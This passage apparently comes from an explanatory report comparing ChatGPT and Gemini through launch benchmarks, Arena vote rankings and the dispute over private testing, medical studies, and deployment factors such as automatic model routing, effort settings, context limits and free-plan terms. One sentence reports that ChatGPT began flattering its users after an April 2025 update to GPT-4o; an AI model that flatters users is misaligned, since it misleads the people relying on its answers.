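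Google and OpenAI even use the word "critical" differently. Google calls its main danger thresholds critical capability levels, and it also assesses a second kind, tracked capability levels. At OpenAI, "Critical" is the level above "High". Gemini 3 Pro reached none of Google's critical levels, though it solved 11 of 12 hard challenges on one cybersecurity test, crossing Google's lower alert threshold. OpenAI places both GPT-6.2 models at Critical for cybersecurity. This contrast partly reflects a year of progress between the models, and the rest could come from differences in the models, tests or definitions.

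### When outsiders check the claims

The companies can fairly answer that others can check their tables. OpenAI attached 17 footnotes to the Astra table and printed the extra FrontierCode instruction in full. In its notes on Deep Think, Google says which results it averaged over four or eight runs and which came from a single attempt, and discloses that Gemini itself graded the physics olympiad answers. Many of the tests are public or run by outside organisations.

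Independent testers often rank the models in the same order as the companies do. OpenAI claimed a record for GPT-6.2 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, and Artificial Analysis also ranked it first there. On the full Intelligence Index, Astra came second with 62 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon's 60. Claude Fable 5.2 beat Astra on HLE-Diamond and on the accuracy part of AA-Omniscience.

The claim that GPT-6 Astra was the best model for software engineering had less support. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* used Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. Astra led overall with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. The coding rows in OpenAI's own comparison had already suggested that Astra was not the best in that area.

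Google's figures have also proved hard to reproduce. Google reported scores of 82.8% and 86.4% for two Gemini models. In the forum post *GPQA-Diamond Benchmark Results*, a developer asked why both models scored three to four points lower in the developer's own runs and in those of Artificial Analysis. The gap amounts to six to eight questions on this test, which could happen by chance in a single run. But both outside testers found a similar gap, which makes a difference in prompts or settings more likely.

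The model a company tests is sometimes not the one it sells, and this has also happened on leaderboards that rank models by users' votes. Google announced in 2025 that a version of Gemini Deep Think had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* points out that the public could use only what Google called a "variation" of that model. Epoch AI had to test that variation by hand through the Gemini app because Google offered no API for it.

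In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) also described a "double-blind" method for outside testing, in which a model answers the evaluator's questions inside a sealed part of Google's cloud. Google cannot see the questions, and the evaluator cannot see the model's parameters. The evaluator chooses the questions, and hiding them from Google protects a private test from contamination.

An outside evaluator may test something different from what a launch table measures. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 as "a new standard for professional work". None of the six, including GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

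## What do user votes, reviews and published trials show?

The benchmarks that the companies publish at launch and those run by testing firms need tasks that can be scored, but much of what people ask ChatGPT and Gemini has no official answer. Other comparisons rely on people's judgement, and range from a website that collects millions of votes to a single reviewer with a handful of prompts. Academic researchers, especially in medicine, have also published many studies that put the same questions to both assistants.

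### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena is a public website that ranks models by its users' votes. It opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025). *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the method. A user types any request, gets answers from two anonymous models chosen partly at random, and votes for the better one. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Hiding the names stops a voter from favouring a familiar brand, and because users bring their own questions, there is no fixed answer key to leak.

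A simple win rate would reward a model for facing weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, which gives each model a strength π and assumes that

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

The software looks for the set of strengths that makes the recorded wins and losses most probable. Two models can be ranked against each other without ever having met, provided that a chain of shared opponents connects them. Arena then puts the strengths on a scale like that of chess ratings, where each rating *R* is 400 × log₁₀ π plus a constant. On that scale the formula becomes

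P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400))

For a 20-point lead, the exponent is −0.05. Ten to that power is 0.891, and 1 / 1.891 is 0.529, so voters should prefer the leader about 53% of the time. A 50-point lead gives 57% and a 100-point lead 64%. Small leads also take many votes to confirm. Reliably detecting a 20-point gap would take about 2,400 direct votes between the two models.

### Where the two companies stand

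By 22 November 2026 the text ranking had 427 models and 9.24 million votes, according to Arena (2026). IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, gives the margins of error and the number of votes for that week:

| Ranking | Model | Rating | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 ±10 | 4,262 |
| Text | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 ±5 | 27,193 |
| Text | Gemini 4 Neon | 1,513 ±9 | 5,555 |
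| Web development | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,769 ±15 | 2,093 |
| Web development | GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,766 ±15 | 1,913 |
| Web development | Gemini 4 Neon | 1,765 ±14 | 2,305 |
| Web development | GPT-6 Astra | 1,764 ±8 | 9,391 |
| Web development | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1,754 ±15 | 2,067 |

The two rankings use separate scales, so Carbon's rating of 1,769 does not mean that it is better at building websites than at conversation.

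In web development, where users judge working pages that the models have built, Google and OpenAI are effectively tied. Carbon leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 3 points, so it would be expected to win 50.4% of votes between the two. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads both companies with a score of 1,824 and would be expected to win 58% of votes against Astra.

Google does much better in the text ranking, where it holds the first three places and OpenAI has no model in the top fifteen. GPT-6 Astra joined that ranking in September, so its rating can be no higher than the fifteenth-placed model's 1,493. Carbon would be expected to beat Astra at least about 55% of the time. That is a clear preference across thousands of votes, but a user who compared the two on a few questions could easily prefer Astra.

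Arena also ranks models as agents, judging success by what users do in real sessions, such as downloading the files a model makes, complaining or asking it to try again. Neon is third with a net improvement of 18.3%, and GPT-6.2 Astra is seventh with 13.9%. Neon's 4.4-point lead is only just larger than the margin of error on the gap, which is about 4.2 points if both scores have a margin like the first-placed model's ±3.0 points.

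User votes can rank models very differently from exams. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro finished one question apart on the science test GPQA Diamond, but on Arena's text ranking Gemini 3 Pro is 24th and GPT-5.2, at high effort, is 108th, seven places below a version of ChatGPT-4o from March 2025. Few people ask graduate-level science questions on a chat site, and both answers to an ordinary question may be correct, leaving voters to choose by clarity, length or tone.

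Readers can't be sure which effort setting the voters were judging. On 18 November Arena (2026) listed Neon at "High" effort with 1,518 points. Four days later the site's own page listed it at "xHigh" with 1,512, while IT之家 listed it at "High" with 1,513. The difference in points is well within the margin of error.

### The dispute over private testing

Arena's popularity gave companies a reason to care about their rank. In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site's practices favoured a few large developers. They combined data on 2 million votes and 243 models. As the paper discloses, several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own language models in Arena.

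"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly criticizes Arena's private testing. Before a launch, a company could enter several versions of a model under invented names and publish only the best score. The paper counts 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. It also names OpenAI as a beneficiary, but Arena replied that it had run nine such tests for Cohere that year, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI, which would mean three to five for OpenAI.

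As on a benchmark, choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if every version is equally good. The researchers showed this by secretly entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena answered that the two margins of error overlap, so the difference is noise. Arena is right, but a company that may hide the lower score can still benefit from that noise by publishing only the higher one.

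The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. In the paper's simulation, choosing the best of 20 versions raised the score by about 50 points, although a summary elsewhere in the paper gives 100 points from only ten versions. Arena objected that these numbers depend on how much the simulated versions differ, and that the researchers had chosen that amount arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes arrive.

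A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for identical versions. Judging by the table above, a model with 3,000 votes has a margin of error of about 12 points, or a standard error of 6. The best of 50 identical entries would score about 2.25 standard errors too high on average, a gain of 13 or 14 points. An 11-point gain changes the expected win rate by less than two percentage points, but on 22 November it would have lifted the tenth-placed model to fourth.

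Real versions of a model usually differ, which can make the gain larger. The researchers entered two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Arena defends the practice, saying that a good test should help companies find their best model and that any sizeable gain must come from a better model. The second claim is true if "better" means "preferred by Arena's voters". But a company that enters ten versions can pick the one that suits those voters, which gives it an advantage over a rival that enters one, even if their models are equally useful to everyone else.

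In April 2025 Meta advertised a high Arena score for Llama 4 Maverick, but the score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model it released. The released model now ranks 260th.

### Who receives the votes

The second complaint was about unequal access to data. A company that serves its own model through an API sees every prompt that Arena users send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in as many as 34% of votes, while the highest figure for the small developer Reka was 3.3%.

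Arena replied that the paper had undercounted open models by leaving out families such as Llama and Gemma, and put their share at 40.9%. The paper's final figures are close to that, with 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones, or 38.6% in total. Arena also said that it shows the strongest models more often to give users a better experience, and that the largest companies happen to have many of them.

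Extra prompts are useful to a developer because some prompts recur. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To find out how much a developer could gain, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on the same amount of data, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it from Arena. Each copy answered 500 difficult prompts from ArenaHard, a fixed test that Arena had made from its users' questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

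| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, did not improve. The model had apparently become better at giving answers the judge preferred on Arena-style questions without gaining broader knowledge.

Arena pointed out that no human had voted in this experiment. The researchers replied that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the human ones. But that figure comes from comparing models that developers had trained in many different ways, and a model trained on Arena data could score better with an automatic judge than with people. The experiment shows that the data can be valuable, but not that Google or OpenAI trained on it. It also doesn't show that either gained an advantage over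 the other, since their shares of the data were almost equal. On that point, the paper is a stronger argument against comparing Gemini with a small open model than against comparing it with ChatGPT.

Changes in Arena's mix of questions also complicate comparisons between any two models. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that Arena retires keeps a rating based on the old mix. The researchers found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although only 47 were officially listed as retired. In a simulation with four invented models, retiring one halfway through a change in the mix altered the order of the rest.

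### What Arena changed

Arena promised several changes in its reply, and its rules, last updated on 30 April, include most of them (Arena, 2026). The site now keeps a public list of retired models and has published its ranking software. Once it starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test or withhold the score. If a company tested a model privately before release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in, which reduces the benefit of a score that was high by chance.

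Companies may still test as many private versions as Arena has room for, and they receive the results and conversations privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for a fixed limit, such as three versions at a time, and for the publication of every score. Arena adopted neither proposal. A reader who sees a new Gemini or GPT model enter near the top doesn't know how many other versions did worse in private testing.

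Since May 2026 Arena has also counted votes from ordinary conversations on its site. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) explains that 10% of these conversations now turn into a contest between two randomly chosen models. These votes involve longer and harder requests, but voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had already been talking to. Someone who had started with a Gemini model was more likely to prefer another Gemini model, perhaps because its answer matched the earlier ones in style. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings.

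### Length, formatting and tone

Arena uses the same technique to correct for style. Voters tend to prefer long answers with headings, bold type and lists, whether or not the content is better. To separate the two, Arena added the length of each answer and the number of headings, bold phrases and lists to its statistical model. The gap that goes into the win-rate formula is then:

Gap = (*R*_A − *R*_B) + *c*₁ × (difference in length) + *c*₂ × (difference in headings) + …

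The software estimates the weights *c* and the ratings together from the votes. As an invented example, suppose model A leads model B by 20 points, A's answers are 400 tokens longer on average, and every extra 100 tokens are worth 5 points. Length then explains the whole lead, and the corrected ratings are equal. When Arena first applied the correction in 2024, OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added the number of emojis and how positive an answer sounds to the correction.

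The correction can mistake useful content for style, since a longer answer sometimes wins because it contains something useful that the shorter one left out. It also adjusts only for features a program can count, so a model still gets credit when a voter prefers its answer because it is confident or flattering, or because the voter missed a mistake in it.

The order of models in a ranking can depend on who votes and how the votes are corrected. Scale AI, the data company behind SWE-bench Pro, launched a rival ranking in 2025 that collects votes while people use its chat service. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) corrects for length, formatting and loading time, and placed OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat first and Claude Opus 4.1 second. On Arena's text ranking today, Claude Opus 4.1 is 92nd and GPT-5 Chat is 126th.

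These rankings are somewhat useful to people who want a general assistant for everyday questions, since the voters use the models in much the same way. They are less useful to someone with long documents. When Singh and colleagues studied the site, it cut off prompts at 12,000 characters. Its users also leaned towards software developers, and in one sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

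### Reviews and one-person tests

A press review can report details that a rating hides. Some early testers found that GPT-6.2 got stuck in loops, which would matter to a reader who depends on long unattended tasks. Reviews are much less reliable when they base a score on a few prompts. If two equally good assistants get the same ten prompts, one of them will win seven or more about a third of the time.

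A reviewer who knows which assistant wrote each answer may also favour the expected winner. Marie Haynes, who writes about search engine optimisation (SEO), the work of making websites easier to find, avoided this problem by testing three Gemini models blind. In *I Blind-Tested 3 Gemini Models On Real SEO Questions* (2026), Gemini 4 Neon beat Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 3.8 Flash on five of six questions.

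If the three models were equally good, Neon would win at least five of the six questions less than 2% of the time, and one of the three would do so about 5% of the time. The result is therefore some evidence that Neon really was better, but it is very imprecise, since the share of similar questions Neon would win could be anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%.

Arena's voters also preferred Neon, but by a much smaller margin. Its ratings for the three models imply that Neon would give the best of the three answers about 36% of the time. At that rate, it would win five of six questions only about once in 40 tests. Haynes may have been lucky, Neon may be especially good at SEO questions, or her taste may differ from the average voter's. We can't tell which from six questions and one judge. A second judge would show how much the result depended on taste, and another fifty questions would show whether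 it was luck. The test is still useful to Haynes, because she is choosing a model to suit her own questions and preferences. She tested only Google's models, so her results provide no evidence about ChatGPT.

### Published studies in medicine

Medical researchers have compared the assistants more often than almost anyone else. In a typical study, they give ChatGPT, Gemini and sometimes doctors the same exam questions or patient descriptions, and specialists mark the answers. A meta-analysis pools the results of many such studies.

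One of the largest reviews, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI and physicians* (Takita, Kabata, Walston and colleagues, 2025), combined 83 studies and found that the models' average diagnostic accuracy was 52.1% (95% confidence interval 47.0% to 57.1%). The models did about as well as non-specialist doctors, while specialists were 15.8 percentage points more accurate than the models. The interval describes only the average. Accuracy varied far more between individual studies, because some used textbook cases and others used rare or deliberately difficult ones.

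These results are of little use for comparing ChatGPT with Gemini. GPT-4 appeared in 54 of the studies and GPT-3.5 in 40, but only a few tested a Gemini model. A lower average for one company could just mean that its models faced harder cases. Takita and colleagues also judged 76% of the studies to have a high risk of bias, mainly because the test sets were small and nobody could tell whether the models had already seen the cases in training.

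A network meta-analysis deals with the first problem better because it relies on comparisons within each study and links the studies through the models they share, much as Arena links models through shared opponents. *Accuracy of Large Language Models When Answering Clinical Research Questions* (Wang, Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) did this for 168 papers with 35,896 questions and 3,063 patient cases. It ranked the models by a score from 0 to 1 that reflects how likely each one is to be near the top. GPT-4o came first on questions with a fixed answer, with 0.92, and Gemini came first on triage and classification (deciding how urgent a case is or which group it belongs to), with 0.96. The score doesn't show the size of a model's lead, so a model with 0.96 can be only slightly more accurate than the next one.

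Many of the underlying papers have the same faults. Some name only "ChatGPT" or "Gemini" without the model version. Others ask each question once and ignore the variation between runs. The question sets are also often too small to support the papers' claims. If one assistant gets 75 of 100 questions right and the other gets 70, the 5-point gap has a margin of error of about 12 points.

Publication also takes so long that the results are usually out of date. Takita and colleagues ended their search in June 2024 and published the following March. By August 2025 Google was already selling Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a paper published that month included Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from early 2024. Another, from December 2025, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although OpenAI had released GPT-5 that August. Such papers can still be good evidence about the models they tested, but a doctor who opens either app today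 will not get those models.

Researchers have responded with checklists for what a study must report. MI-CLEAR-LLM, from 2024, is the shortest and applies to studies of language models' accuracy in healthcare. The required details are the exact model and query dates, the number of attempts and how the researchers combined them, the full prompts, and whether each question had its own conversation. TRIPOD-LLM, which Gallifant and colleagues published in January 2025, extends an older checklist for medical prediction models. It has 19 main items and covers work from developing a model to using it in a hospital. CHART, also from 2025, has 12 main items and is for studies of chatbots that give health advice, the category that includes most comparisons of ChatGPT and Gemini.

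The checklists make a study easier to judge and repeat, but following them does not make its question set larger or its models newer. Researchers can partly overcome the delay by publishing their questions and marking rules, so that others can run the same test on GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon. But published questions can end up in the training data of later models. Under MI-CLEAR-LLM, researchers should state whether their test data was independent of the model's training data. For ChatGPT and Gemini, they can be sure it was only if they wrote the questions themselves and kept them private until the test.

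## How much of the difference comes from deployment?

Even the latest benchmark results may not reflect the answers people get in the ChatGPT and Gemini apps. Testing firms usually send questions to a named model through the API, while the apps add several steps between the question and the model. Each step can make the answer better or worse.

On a free plan, which model answers can alone matter more than the gap between the two companies' best models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon are one point apart on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while two of the models that may answer a free Gemini user are 39 points apart.

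### From prompt to answer

When someone gives an assistant a 60-page contract and asks which clauses are unusual, the first thing that matters is their subscription plan. Google's *Changes to Gemini model access and limits*, a help page from October 2026, lists only Flash-Lite, the lightest line of Gemini models, for people without a plan. AI Plus, the cheapest subscription, adds Flash, and AI Pro and AI Ultra also add Pro. A developer who uses the API can choose any model it offers.

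The app then selects a model. Li (2026) reports in *Free Gemini users now on ‘Auto’ models as app adds thinking levels* that free Gemini users can no longer choose one, because their menu offers only "Auto". HelenTech's *Gemini アプリ、無料ユーザーは「自動モード」のみに。回答の深さを選ぶ 3 段階も追加* (2026) says this setting sends most prompts to Flash-Lite and may send those that need deeper reasoning to Flash or Pro. Free ChatGPT uses a single model, GPT-6 Luna. Paying users may not always get the model they choose either. Beebom Gadgets reported in spring 2026 that the Gemini app would switch to another model when demand for Pro was very high.

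Automatic model selection can also fail. OpenAI introduced it in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025. The next day, Sam Altman wrote that it had broken for part of launch day and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber". The models had not changed, so a benchmark run through the API would not have shown the problem.

The third step sets the reasoning effort. The Gemini app has offered low, medium and high settings since October, and higher settings use up a person's allowance faster. Launch tables often report scores at a model's highest setting, which the app may not offer.

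The app sends the model hidden instructions along with the user's question. These can set the tone, give the date and describe the available tools. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, ChatGPT started flattering its users. OpenAI first reduced the problem by changing the hidden instructions, without changing the model, and then restored the model's previous version. Someone who tests a model through the API doesn't get the app's instructions and either writes their own or sends none.

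An app can also search the web or read connected accounts, while tests such as HLE-Diamond are run without tools. A weak model that finds a good search result may therefore answer a factual question better in the app than its benchmark score would suggest. Search can also make the answer worse if the model relies on a poor page.

Safety filters may block the prompt, or withhold the answer after the model has written it. They also operate outside the apps, as the blocked tasks on GDPx showed. But an app can combine filters with hidden instructions and the model's own training to refuse, so a user who gets a refusal can't tell which of them caused it.

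The 60-page contract is too long for Gemini's free context limit. In April 2026 Google listed limits of 32,000 tokens for free users, 128,000 for AI Plus and one million for AI Pro and Ultra. It equates a million tokens with 1,500 pages, so the free limit is about 48 pages. Google warns that answers may miss some of the content when a document exceeds the limit. Free ChatGPT has a limit of 27,000 tokens in its Instant mode, or about 40 pages by the same conversion. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, one of the models that a free user may get, accepts a million tokens through the API.

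The limit also makes a model's API score on the document test GDP.pdf a poor guide to how its free version handles long files. The test draws on 4,592 pages for its 100 tasks, an average of about 46 pages per task if the tasks share no documents. A task of that length would nearly fill the free Gemini window, which must also hold the hidden instructions, the question and the answer.

### The free plans in late 2026

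Most people use the free versions. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, of whom 50 million, or about 6%, were paying subscribers.

OpenAI moved free ChatGPT to GPT-6 Luna on 7 October, and two days later Google limited free Gemini users to Auto. On 12 November Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, called the company's "daily driver" for work by agents. Free users cannot select it. The app decides from the prompt whether to use it, according to the Chinese news report *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (凤凰网, 2026).

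*Gemini gratuit contre ChatGPT gratuit* (2026), from the French review site Le Recul, compared the two free plans on 4 December using scores from Artificial Analysis. It treats free Gemini as two products, one for each model that may answer. Google cites the same index scores for Hydrogen, but the scores for Flash-Lite and Luna come only from Le Recul. The last column below, calculated from these figures, gives the largest share of prompts that Flash-Lite could answer before free Gemini's average fell below free ChatGPT's.

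| Measure | Hydrogen | Flash-Lite | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini leads if Flash-Lite's share is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, default effort | 51 | 12 | 18 | 85% |
| Intelligence Index, best effort | 54 | 12 | 28 | 62% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1, Luna at default effort | 56.1% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1, Luna at maximum effort | 56.1% | 1.0% | 12.6% | 79% |

For the first row, let *s* be the share of prompts that go to Flash-Lite and assume that the rest go to Hydrogen. Then:

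Average for free Gemini = 12*s* + 51(1 − *s*) = 51 − 39*s*

This is higher than Luna's 18 when *s* is below 33/39, or 84.6%. The threshold would fall to 77% if Luna's true score were three points higher and rise to 92% if it were three points lower.

Google has not published the share of free prompts that go to Flash-Lite. According to HelenTech and Le Recul, Google's help page puts it at "most", which could mean 55% or 95%. At 55%, free Gemini would score about 30 points on the index, well ahead of free ChatGPT, but at 95% it would score about 14 and fall behind. Le Recul adds that Google wrote this description before it released Hydrogen, and that the app does not show which model has answered. The scores alone therefore don't establish which free plan is better.

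A simple average is also a crude measure, mainly because Auto does not assign prompts at random. If Auto works well, it sends hard prompts to the strong model and leaves Flash-Lite those that any of the three models could answer. Suppose 90% of prompts are easy and all three models get them right. On the hard 10%, Hydrogen succeeds half the time, Luna 20% of the time and Flash-Lite 10%. If Auto sends every hard prompt to Hydrogen and every easy one to Flash-Lite, free Gemini answers 95% of prompts correctly and free ChatGPT 92%. The simple average of index scores would put Gemini behind, 15.9 to 18.

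That result depends on how well Auto recognises hard prompts. In the same example, Gemini keeps its lead if Auto sends at least a quarter of them to Hydrogen; otherwise, ChatGPT is better. A short but hard question, such as whether two medicines are safe together, can look easy, and users cannot select Hydrogen themselves if Auto doesn't.

The index is also mostly professional work, such as long coding tasks and research problems, that few people give to a free assistant. A six-point gap between Luna and Flash-Lite may make little difference to someone who wants a recipe or a polite email. Auto may also use Pro, so it isn't limited to two models.

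Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a false answer when it fails to give a correct one. Le Recul reports rates of 8.5% for Hydrogen, 26.7% for Flash-Lite and 79.4% for Luna. Any mixture of the two Gemini models would therefore have a lower rate than Luna, at least on this test. Web search may reduce the gap in the apps, because a model that finds the answer is less likely to guess.

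Hydrogen has an advantage, but it took 17.8 seconds to begin its reply, compared with 4.6 seconds for both Flash-Lite and Luna. Free ChatGPT gives consistent but fairly weak answers at a constant speed, while free Gemini varies in both quality and speed from one prompt to the next. So two people who each try five questions could easily reach opposite conclusions about Gemini, even if both accurately describe the answers they got.

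### What effort and the harness add

Luna's index score rises from 18 at its default setting to 28 at its best, a larger gap than its six-point lead over Flash-Lite. On the programming test Terminal-Bench 4.1, Luna passes five times as many tasks at maximum effort as at the default. The effort level OpenAI gives free users therefore affects the comparison about as much as the choice between Luna and Flash-Lite.

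Stronger models also do better with more effort. GPT-6 Astra gains 14 index points between low and maximum effort, and each extra point adds about 34 cents to the cost of a task. Someone who asks for a chart of monthly sales would probably not notice the difference, but a company that runs thousands of difficult tasks might find it worth the money.

Default settings can differ even between models from the same company. According to Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*, that model uses medium effort through the API unless the developer changes it. Hydrogen's default is high. A developer who switched from one model to the other without setting the effort would also change the effort level, and might credit any improvement entirely to the new model.

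The harness can have a larger effect than effort, especially on long tasks. The clearest single-model evidence is GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games. At low effort, Astra scored 80.5 points higher with the harness that keeps its hidden reasoning than with ARC Prize's standard harness. Its best results with the two harnesses differed by 37.2 points.

More effort raised the score by 45 points with the standard harness but by only 2 with the other, partly because that score was already near the maximum. The benefit of extra effort therefore depends on the harness, and a test report that gives only one of these settings is incomplete. The harness probably matters far less for a single question in a chat window than in these long games, where losing track of earlier reasoning hurts performance.

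Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index of September 2026 listed each model with the software that ran it. GPT-6 Astra scored 67 in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70 in Anthropic's Claude Code. The three-point gap is therefore between two combinations of model and software.

It is easier to tell whether a difference comes from the model when both models run in the same harness. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both ran in Codex at maximum effort. Astra scored two points higher and used a third as many tokens, at about the same cost per task. Since the software was the same, the new model probably caused the difference. ChatGPT and Gemini can't be compared this way as products, because each company's app comes with its own harness.

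### The same name, a different product

Companies change their products between tests, sometimes without telling users. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would give. The researchers attributed part of the drop to the June version's weaker response to requests to think step by step.

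They also gave the models 50 easy programming problems and counted the answers that ran without editing. For GPT-4, the share fell from 52% to 10%. Many news reports took this to mean that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had partly measured a change of format. The June version had begun to put marks around its code so that a website would display it as a separate block. The test submitted the whole reply to a checking program, which rejected the marks. The fall disappears when the marks are removed. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capability, what it can do with a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, what it does with a particular prompt. The study showed that behaviour had changed a great deal in three months, but it could not show that capability had fallen.

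A change in behaviour matters in practice, regardless of what the model is capable of. Software that ran GPT-4's replies directly would have broken in June because of the format change, which would hardly have affected someone reading the code on screen.

A more recent case is Gemini's free plan, which Google restricted on 9 October 2026. On 13 October, Sanz (2026), in *¿Gemini te va peor?*, told readers who had noticed a difference that they were not imagining it, because free accounts had lost the stronger models. The next day, Gouin-Peyrot (2026), in *Google Gemini*, reported that a growing number of users were complaining of less relevant answers and asked whether the new limits were responsible.

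The complaints are consistent with the change but don't show how large its effect was. Satisfied users seldom write in, and users who have just read about a downgrade may look for faults. To measure the effect, a tester would need answers to the same prompts from before and after 9 October, and graders who didn't know which was which. However, the loss of the stronger models is a much better documented cause than any in 2023, because Google announced it on its help page.

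Even the details of this announced change are hard to establish. Mehta (2026), in *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans*, wrote that free users would keep Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Lellouche (2026), in *Vous utilisez Gemini sans payer ?*, and Sanz both named Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which is more likely because Google had released it in July. Lellouche wrote that free users would lose Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Sanz wrote 3.6 Flash. Google's table lists "Flash-Lite", "Flash" and "Pro" without version numbers, so Google can replace the model behind each label without changing the page.

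Sanz also advised readers to subscribe to AI Plus to get back both Flash and Pro. According to Google's table, AI Plus includes Flash but not Pro, so a reader who followed this advice would have paid without getting the strongest model. Sanz presented the 32,000-token limit as new, although Google had listed it for free users in April.

Retiring a model can affect app users and developers differently. OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, so although developers can still repeat a test of it through the API, the result no longer applies to any model ChatGPT users can choose. An app can also get a feature or a version of a model that the API does not offer, as with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

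Some changes last only hours. On its April help page, Google reserved the right to change limits without notice when capacity is short, with users who lack a Pro or Ultra plan affected first. Because of this and automatic switching at times of high demand, a review written on a busy afternoon may describe a different service from one written at night. A careful reviewer would record the time and repeat the test on another day.

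### Price, limits, advertising and privacy

Someone choosing between the free plans has to weigh several things that no test of answer quality includes. Le Recul's comparison found these differences:

| | Free Gemini | Free ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | Allowance renews every five hours, with a weekly cap | Unlimited everyday text |
| Advertising | None by default | Yes, including in France since late August 2026 |
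| Conversations used for training | Yes by default, for adults | Yes by default |

Since May 2026, Google has based its usage allowance on computing power, taking into account the complexity of the prompt, the features used and the length of the conversation. AI Plus gives twice the free allowance, AI Pro four times and AI Ultra 20 or 80 times. Google does not say how many prompts the free allowance covers, so a price per prompt cannot be calculated. AI Plus cost €4.99 a month in France when Lellouche wrote about it, and students could get it free for a year.

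API prices give some idea of why free plans have limits. Hydrogen costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, so a prompt that fills the free context limit and gets a 2,000-token answer would cost a developer about 6 cents. Google's own costs are probably lower, but it has to cover them for very many people. LeMagIT's *IA : Gemini 4 Hydrogen pèche (lui aussi) par gourmandise* (2026) criticised Hydrogen for using too many tokens on long reasoning. High token use would give Google a reason to send simple prompts to a lighter model, though the company may have other reasons.

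OpenAI covers some of its costs with advertisements. In late August it extended them to 31 European countries, on its Free plan and on Go, its low-cost subscription. ChatGPT selects the advertisements based on the current conversation. This targeting may matter more to someone asking about debt or an illness than a few points on a capability index.

On their free plans, both companies use conversations to train their models unless the user changes the setting. A lawyer who wants to compare how well the assistants summarise a confidential document should first check that setting or use a business account whose contract excludes training.

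Connections to other software can be enough to decide which assistant someone chooses. Hydrogen can use files in Google Drive and messages in Gmail, and in the spring Google added links to the design service Canva, the grocery service Instacart and the restaurant booking service OpenTable. *Google just made its best Gemini agent free* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that on 18 November Google also opened its Gemini agent, which can shop and telephone businesses, to free users. A quality test that asks for text answers measures neither these abilities nor mistakes such as ordering the wrong item.

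### What the user numbers count

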